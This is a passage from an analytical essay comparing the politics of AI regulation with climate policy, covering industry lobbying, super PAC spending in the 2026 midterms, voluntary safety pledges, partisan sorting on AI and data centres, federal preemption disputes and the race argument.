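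The growth is steep, but it began from a very low base. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, while Meta spent $5.1 million. Anthropic's spending has therefore risen about fortyfold in three years, but UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Climate lobbying averaged $90 million a quarter in 2009. That figure covers every organisation on both sides, so it isn't directly comparable with spending by three companies, but it suggests how much AI lobbying could grow if a strict federal bill came close to passing.

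The lobbying totals don't show what the companies wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company that lists a bill in its filing may be for or against it, and that its spending doesn't prove it got its way. Anthropic's filing covers, among other things, export controls and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI's includes security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the lobbying has been as much about winning government support for the industry as about preventing regulation.

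### How companies weaken laws after they pass

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied clean energy laws in Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and found that the fight over a law often began after it passed. In 2005 Texas passed a law to become a leader in solar power. Fossil fuel companies had made the wording more ambiguous and then argued that the solar requirement was not binding, so solar power took another decade to recover there. UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* also gives her example of mercury, which Congress moved to limit in 1990. Utilities fought the rules in court until 2011.

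Legislators often can't predict what a technical law will do, a problem she calls the "fog of enactment". In an interview in Niskanen Center's *When and where can climate policy succeed*, she describes Congress concentrating on provisions that turned out not to matter and neglecting those that did. Once the effects become clear, the companies that stand to lose organise to change or repeal the law. Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a mostly admiring review, objects that she divides the world too neatly into good and bad sides. Some utilities supported clean electricity standards because they owned nuclear plants that would profit. Advocates for poorer customers often sided with the utilities on payments for rooftop solar power, since wealthier homeowners collected most of the money.

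Several AI laws have already been weakened or postponed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied the governor, and the version she agreed to sign in December cut both figures by 90 percent. Colorado passed its law on automated decisions in 2024 and postponed its start the following year. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

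Laws on the most advanced AI models are especially open to industry influence because they leave so much undefined. Illinois, for example, will require audits that nobody has yet defined. The companies will strongly influence the definition because they know far more about their systems than state officials do. The climate reporting rules of 1990 were less open to this influence because a power station's carbon dioxide emissions are easy to define and measure.

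### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs tried to shape AI policy in 2026. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic gave millions to a connected non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections.

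NDTV Profit reports the totals:

| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are almost no evidence of which had more influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win and the other eight had had even chances, it would have expected 44 winners even if its spending changed no votes. Stan (2026) writes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Shortly before election day, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election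 races.

Safe seats improved the win record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry super PAC that was the model for Leading the Future. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She concludes that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losing candidates.

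The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation probably did not gain a vote. Their spending may have frightened other state legislators who were thinking of writing AI bills. It also drew protests from many OpenAI employees after the race, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million.

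Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in heavily Republican South Carolina. Stan puts its spending there at $4.8 million, and NDTV Profit at more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote major state AI laws, to the House.

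Money spent on safe seats still buys access, because grateful members of Congress take donors' phone calls. Those members can help to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. Suppose that a bill must get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then be signed by the president, with an 80 percent chance at each of the five steps. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An opponent who halves the chance at any one step cuts that to 16 percent, while a supporter who makes one step certain raises it only to 41 percent. But donors can't rely on a politician's gratitude. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

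Spending on AI policy is far less one-sided than climate lobbying, where the fossil fuel side has a ten-to-one advantage. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Infobae that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, but he is wrong at least about election spending. However, much of the money for regulation comes from people whose fortunes depend on an AI company, and it could stop if Anthropic changed its position.

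### Companies that ask for limits

Fossil fuel companies spent years casting doubt on global warming, while several AI companies warn publicly about the dangers of AI and ask governments to act. According to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

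The same companies have been less willing to bind themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. The accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

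Voluntary promises have a poor record in climate policy. In the 1990s, American electric utilities could join a federal programme called Climate Challenge and choose their own targets for reducing emissions. Eric Welch, Allan Mazur and Stuart Bretschneider (2000) compared members with non-members and found that membership made no difference to how much they cut. The White House accord at least includes audits, which could be more useful than self-chosen targets, but companies can leave if they dislike their audits.

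Olson's theory offers a charitable explanation for a company that drops its own pledge and then asks for rules on everyone. If slower development makes the world safer, all the AI companies share the benefit, but a company that slows down alone bears the cost, so each would rather the others slowed down. A binding rule solves this, though Olson expected a group as small as a handful of companies to reach an agreement without one. But he also expected small groups of firms to use the same ability to raise prices, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that meetings between people in the same trade tend to end in "a conspiracy against the public". An agreement to release new models more slowly would look much like a cartel limiting its output. This may be why OpenAI has been lobbying for antitrust protection, and it is a good reason for a public authority, not the companies, to set the pace.

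Some companies also asked for climate rules. From 2007 BP, General Electric, several utilities and some environmental groups campaigned for a cap on emissions through the US Climate Action Partnership. Brulle describes research by the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, who noticed that some members also belonged to a coal lobby that opposed climate legislation. He saw their support as a hedge to get a tolerable law if they couldn't prevent one. The partnership's corporate lobbying stopped once the threat of a law had passed. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years. In 2021 Greenpeace secretly recorded an ExxonMobil lobbyist saying that the tax would never happen and that supporting it was a useful talking point. The company's chief executive disowned the remarks.

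It therefore matters more which bills a company supports. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic obtained amendments to it and then told Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI called for mandatory rules in 2026, after its president, Brockman, had given millions to a network opposing one of the best-known authors of such rules. He gave the money personally, and people in a company can disagree. A clearer test will be whether OpenAI supports a federal bill that Congress might pass, and whether it still does so if the bill leaves stricter state laws in place.

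### Alarm, marketing or distraction

The simplest explanation for the companies' warnings is that their leaders believe them. Altman wrote in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI product to sell at the time. Amodei was publishing research on AI accidents by 2016. Leaders who sincerely fear a technology can still be wrong about it, want to win, and believe that they should be the ones to build it.

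If the warnings are marketing, as some sceptics claim, they probably work on some investors. They have worked badly on the general public, since two-thirds of voters in November's NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. The warnings can also reduce a company's sales. In June 2026 the federal government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

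A more serious charge is that the warnings divert attention from the harm that AI already does. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions. In 1953 American cigarette makers decided to answer evidence of harm by demanding more research. He argues that AI companies have a new tactic of talking about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that in September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 called fear-mongering about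 existential risk unconstructive.

No internal document supports the accusation of a deliberate strategy. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza is unlikely, and suspects that executives simply noticed that the message worked. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which he gives as an example, is weak evidence because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. But talk of catastrophe could distract people whether or not anyone intended it to, and researchers can test whether it does.

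*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each type of outcome, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would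 be.

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction theory were right, the headlines should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how that concern changed compared with the control group. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

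| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
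| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results supports the distraction theory, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the question with more people. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The theory therefore looks wrong for ordinary readers, at least over the few minutes of an experiment, though years of such headlines might have a different effect.

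But the experiments tested readers, while the critics mostly worry about officials, whose limited committee time makes it harder to take up two issues at once. The legislative record is mixed. Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. American legislators were evidently not too distracted to act on a present harm. Europe fits the critics' account better. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models began on schedule in August 2025, while the Union postponed those for uses such as hiring, which address the discrimination that Kayser-Bril says the companies wanted people to forget. But European officials blamed missing technical standards and the burden on businesses, and companies that use AI in hiring had their own reasons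 to want a delay. Ordinary lobbying could therefore explain the postponement even if talk of extinction played no part.

### Unions and the neighbours of data centres

Climate policy suffered because its opponents had allies in government whichever side won an election. In his book *Carbon Captured*, Matto Mildenberger calls this the double representation of carbon polluters, whose interests business groups defend on the right and industrial unions defend on the left. In ISEP's *Webinar*, he calls it the most important feature of climate conflict in advanced economies. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) describes how it worked before Kyoto. The United Mine Workers campaigned alongside coal companies. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, feared competition from developing countries if a treaty set no emissions limits for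 them, and became a key supporter of the Senate resolution against such a treaty. The Senate approved the resolution unanimously.

AI developers have much weaker support among unions. Few people who train AI models belong to one, and many union members fear that the models will replace them. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The actors' union urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and the Teamsters have repeatedly pushed California to require human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. Building trades unions, whose members wire and plumb data centres, are the exception and generally want more centres built. They could become allies of AI developers, as the mine workers were of coal companies, although a safety rule for advanced models would threaten few of their jobs unless it also slowed data centre construction.

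People who live near data centres are a newer force, and Olson would expect them to organise because each local group is small and its members are noticeably affected by noise, water use or higher electricity bills. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Climate campaigners had similar allies in the 2000s, when local groups concerned about soot and water helped to stop well over 100 proposed American coal plants. Each cancelled plant directly prevented the emissions that campaigners were worried about. When a town refuses a data centre, however, the developer usually builds it elsewhere, and even a nationwide shortage would only slow AI development, without making any particular model safer.

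Companies could also buy off much of this opposition. The electricity bill in Anthropic's lobbying filing, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would make developers pay for the power their data centres need. That would remove one of the neighbours' strongest complaints without changing the rules on dangerous models. Unions could make a similar bargain over jobs, as some coal unions have done in return for support for displaced miners. A legislator who won her seat by opposing data centres has good reason to vote for cheaper electricity, but she has made no promise about audits of advanced models.

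## Party alignment

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and many of them had campaigned against data centres and technology companies. Their victory could give AI laws a majority, but it could also lead Republicans to oppose those laws because Democrats want them, as happened with many Republicans on climate laws.

### How sorting blocked climate laws

Party sorting delays a law when party leaders take opposed positions on an issue and their supporters, most of whom haven't thought much about it, adopt the view of the leaders they trust. Members of the U.S. Congress then risk losing their next primary election if they cooperate with the other side, so a bill passes only when one party controls the House, the presidency and usually 60 of the 100 Senate seats. The 60 seats are usually needed because 41 senators can keep most bills from a final vote.

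Climate change was not originally a partisan issue in the United States. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, which required power stations to report their carbon dioxide emissions, passed the Senate by 89 votes to 10 and the House by 401 to 25. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed a national cap on emissions.

In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) followed the split among voters through ten yearly Gallup polls. One question was whether the effects of global warming had already begun.

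| Year | Democrats who said yes | Republicans who said yes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60.4% | 49.1% | 11.3 |
| 2008 | 75.6% | 42.2% | 33.4 |
| 2010 | 69.7% | 29.0% | 40.7 |

Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats over the decade, and two-thirds of their movement came in the last two years.

The gap between the parties was wider among people with a college degree. Among Democrats, 79 percent of those with a degree said that warming had begun, compared with 59 percent of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45 and 40 percent. Republicans who claimed to understand the subject very well were less likely to say that warming had begun (37 percent) than those who claimed to understand it less well (44 percent). McCright and Dunlap argue that people who follow an issue hear more from the politicians and broadcasters they already trust, so the best informed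 end up furthest apart. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, similarly concluded from Gallup polls taken in 1990, 2000 and 2010 that voters divided along party lines only once they had learned where their leaders stood.

Researchers disagree about which leaders made Republican voters more sceptical of climate science. Most accounts blame Republican politicians and industry-funded sceptics. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put much of the blame on Democrats. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to count how often politicians of each party appeared in climate news. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in the coverage. They then ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it.

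*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay, reports that politicians appeared in about a quarter of climate news stories around the time of the Kyoto Protocol and in more than half by 2014. Democrats have at times appeared in over half of all climate stories, while Republicans have recently appeared in fewer than a tenth. In 2007, Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News's climate stories. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science, so Republican voters heard a mixed message from their own party and a very clear one from Democrats.

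The experiment is decent evidence that praise from the wrong party can put people off, though it recruited paid online volunteers and measured their views only once. The timing is harder to interpret because Republican belief fell fastest between 2008 and 2010, when a Democratic president took office, Republican politicians turned more openly against climate policy, and a deep recession made people less interested in the environment. Any of these could account for part of the drop. Belief also fell by 6 points among Democrats.

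Matthew Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding (2018) compared 25 countries and found that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was strongest and most consistent in the United States, and weak in most countries. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found evidence that politicians are responsible for this rather than conservatism itself. American conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about warming, but following the news had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Conservative parties in other countries have also opposed climate policy. Australia's conservative government repealed a carbon price in 2014, two years after it began, and in October 2025 the leader of Britain's Conservatives promised to repeal the climate act that nearly all her party's MPs had supported in 2008.

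### Signs of sorting on AI

If AI were becoming a partisan issue as climate change did, polls would likely show a widening gap between the parties' supporters, votes in Congress would split by party, and leaders would use their position on AI to signal which side they are on.

Polls so far don't show a widening gap between the parties. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were mainly concerned. By 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent. The gap closed because concern among Democrats rose by 20 points. If it keeps rising, a new gap will open, with Democrats more concerned than Republicans.

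Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that gives faint evidence that worry about AI may be growing more slowly among Republicans. Among all voters, 63 percent were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it probably rose by only 2 or 3 among Republicans. But the poll of 1,001 people included only about 400 from each party, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. Eight in ten voters, including majorities in both parties, preferred careful development to a faster pace meant to stay ahead of countries like China.

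Data centres divide the parties more. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans opposed building data centres in their communities. More than half of each group was opposed, but the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is already twice the gap on global warming in 2001, when Republicans were also split about evenly. By 2010, only 29 percent of Republicans thought that warming had begun.

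Similarly, in the November exit polls, most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that this link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but they can't tell whether people chose Democrats because they disliked data centres or came to dislike data centres because Democrats did. The second explanation would mean that voters have begun to sort by party on this issue.

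Voters did not elect Democrats mainly to regulate AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a figure of 56 percent who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but they could name any number of such factors. CBS News (2026) found that voters most often named the economy as their single most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, and that about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor.

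### Votes on AI in Congress

The best single piece of evidence against party sorting on AI is a pair of Senate votes on 1 July 2025. In May, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that freeze, adopting an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. A few hours later, it passed the rest of the bill, which cut clean energy subsidies, by 51 to 50, with every Democrat opposed.

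Senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the campaign for the freeze, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Blackburn was mainly concerned about children and musicians whose voices AI can copy, and many Republican governors objected because they wanted to keep their own powers. Few of the 99 voted out of concern about losing control of AI. Still, no comparable climate vote has been this lopsided since the Senate's unanimous resolution before Kyoto, which opposed a treaty.

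Congress has held no floor vote on the safety of the most advanced models, so the next best evidence of party alignment is who sponsors the bills. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful systems to federal testing, including tests for loss of control, before releasing them. Hawley has since joined another Democrat, Chris Murphy, in a bill that would make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents.

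Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Lau and colleagues report that an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus formed in the House in November, with two Democratic chairs and one Republican. It has more than two dozen members.

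The lead sponsors of the bills that Crowell & Moring list suggest where agreement may run out.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Capito (Republican) and others | Faster permits, and protection for electricity customers from data centre costs |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Rounds (Republican), with Warner (Democrat) | Advice to Congress on helping workers adjust to AI |
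| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Liability for hacking by AI agents |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Audits, incident reports and emergency powers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat) | A working means of shutting systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists |

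The AI bills that would stop something come from the left, while those with sponsors from both parties mostly require reports, audits or compensation. Climate bills once divided similarly, since Republicans who would not cap emissions were often willing to fund research. But the split is not complete outside Congress. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

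### AI as a party badge

Leaders are closer to a party split on AI than voters or legislators are. According to Axios, President Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails in September 2026, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. He also campaigned for data centres and said people who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without them. In December 2025 he had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

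*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democratic candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who ran against data centres and won. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said afterwards that the Democratic majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". That phrase presents AI as a dispute about wealth, on which the parties have long been divided. A Republican who supports AI audits may find it harder to vote for them when they are presented that way.

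But some Republicans have defied Trump on AI and done well politically. Doug Fiefia, the Utah state legislator, wrote a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it unanimously. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5 percent to 30.5.

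Fiefia's primary win can't establish that Republican voters wanted his AI bill. He was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social networks, and many things affect local races. But his win weakens the prediction that a Republican who breaks with his party's president on AI will lose his next primary. On climate, the usual example of a Republican losing after breaking with his party is Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who supported a carbon tax and lost his 2010 primary by more than 40 points.

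Trump's own record also doesn't fit well with the idea that a position on AI marks party identity. In June 2026 his administration stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model, and he set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. After the midterms, Miller and colleagues found Republican strategists who thought the party's message on AI had failed. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the pro-regulation network Public First with a former Republican congressman, expects politicians of both parties to turn critical of technology companies by 2028. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, both parties would be competing for the same voters and neither could use the issue to set itself apart.

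### The preemption dispute

Disagreement within each party has held up federal AI law. The dispute is over how far that law should preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter.

In June, three Republicans and three Democrats released Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions that state attorneys general could enforce. Carson objected that this would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and his group ran advertisements against the idea in Trahan's state. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft's freeze on state laws. They feared that companies would use its wording to challenge many other state laws in court.

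The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but states would remain free to protect children.

Supporters of federal preemption argue that a model goes on sale everywhere at once, so fifty sets of rules add costs without adding safety. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, prefers a broad override but would accept one limited to the development of models. The argument is reasonable if the federal rules are at least as strong as the state rules they replace. But there are currently no federal rules, so a broad override would probably leave companies with fewer duties than before.

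Trahan's November rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, which removes that risk but also much of what Republicans stood to gain. The June draft was a trade in which Democrats got federal safety duties and Republicans got one national rulebook. If stricter state laws survive, companies must still comply with each of them. This may be why Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and his hesitation does not show that he opposes safety rules. Politico reports that Trahan may go ahead without him, in which case the most detailed federal bill on advanced AI would no longer be a joint effort.

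### Electricity bills and loss of control

A party can take up some worries about AI and not others. In the August survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment when asked to explain their view of data centres, 15 percent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent mentioned the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

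The Senate has started with electricity costs. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, it voted 73 to 25 to advance the Capito bill in the table above, which would direct federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the cost of supplying data centres. A majority that large could override a veto. There is no sign of a similar majority for audits of advanced models.

Jobs fall between the two. Many people worry about them, and members of both parties have sponsored bills to retrain workers. But the remedies (training grants, tax changes, unemployment insurance) are part of an old argument about the size of government, and the parties could easily split over them while agreeing about model safety.

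Keeping loss of control separate from data centres may protect rules on loss of control. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, a cause loses support when people repeatedly see the other party's politicians promote it. Most of the people who have warned about loss of control are scientists and company heads, whom neither party's supporters have much partisan reason to follow or reject. The Democrats' data centre campaign could change this if they start to present every AI rule as part of it. But loss of control may never reach the top of the agenda unless it is linked to something voters notice, most obviously electricity bills. Supporters of AI safety laws will probably have to accept some risk of partisan sorting to get that attention.

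### The new Congress and the veto

From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to Republicans' 44. They will need four Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. That is a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a fifth of House Republicans, far more than have co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

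The Cato writer thinks the veto will stop the strict bills and leave room for narrow ones, and he welcomes this. He would limit emergency action to cases that meet a precise definition of catastrophe, and would make the government prove its case to a judge before shutting a model down. Democrats might also want to limit emergency power, because the FRONTIER Act would give it to Trump's Commerce Secretary and they plan to investigate the administration's dealings with technology companies.

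Some obstacles have nothing to do with party. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would take work away from their own committees. Eight committees have a claim on the June draft, and all of them will still exist in January.

### Whether one party's victory speeds a law

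Party conflict might make action more likely, because a party that has promised to act has a reason to do so once it wins, and voters can punish it if it doesn't. On this view, agreement between the parties often means that neither cares much about the issue, and the 2022 climate law passed because one party came to care enough to pass it alone.

The 2022 law passed the Senate by 51 to 50 on Vice President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote, and no Republican in either chamber supported it. So a party acting alone can pass a large law. But Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency in only three of the 17 Congresses between Hansen's testimony and the end of 2022, or about once every 11 years. In the first of those three, the House passed an energy tax in 1993, but the Senate dropped it. In the second, the 2009 cap on emissions also failed in the Senate.

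In July 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House, they cut back the 2022 law by the same 51 to 50 Senate margin that had passed it. The tax credit for buyers of electric cars, which had been due to run until 2032, ended that September. Wind and solar projects lost most of their support unless they started building within a year or finished by the end of 2027. Supporters of the law had expected new factories in Republican districts to protect it. 21 House Republicans wrote a letter defending the energy credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the cuts. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage mostly survived. The bipartisan reporting rule of 1990 has lasted longer than most of what Democrats passed alone in 2022.

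AI safety laws would be harder to pass by this route than climate subsidies were. Democrats passed the subsidies in 2022 without 60 Senate votes by using a special budget procedure that covers only taxes and spending. A duty to admit auditors or shut down a dangerous model almost certainly does not qualify. A Democratic president also could not take office before January 2029, more than five and a half years after the experts' statement on extinction.

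The objection is much stronger for the states. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. The three states with laws on the most advanced models, California, New York and Illinois, all passed them under Democratic control, while Fiefia's bill failed in a state that Republicans run. Democratic victories could therefore produce new AI laws within a year or two in states the party governs alone, unless Congress overrides them.

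## National security and the race argument

Opponents of AI rules emphasize that a state's AI law cannot bind a developer in China, much as opponents of climate rules once pointed to Chinese power stations. They usually combine two arguments. The first, the race argument, is that a country or company must not restrain itself when a rival will not. The second is that the technology is itself a source of power, so a government wants it whatever its rivals do. A treaty that binds the rival answers the first argument but not the second, because a government that wants the technology for its own armed forces would have to give it up too.

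### Rivals and fuel in climate policy

The US Senate stated the race argument about climate plainly five months before the Kyoto conference. Governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the coming protocol would put no new commitments on developing countries, a group that included China, India and South Korea. *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd-Hagel resolution, advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting specific limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the resolution. Sixty-five senators from both parties sponsored it, and it passed 95 to 0, according to ProPublica.

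Byrd accepted that climate change was a threat. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record, he worried that the protocol could hurt American industry while "failing to address a looming threat to the global environment". He objected to both its cost and its futility, and the second objection had some force. China's emissions more than doubled between 1997 and 2010, and passed those of the United States in about 2006. The EPA repeated the futility objection when it repealed the endangerment finding in 2026 but, unlike Byrd, did not ask for a better treaty.

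The resolution had no legal force. However, a treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, and President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

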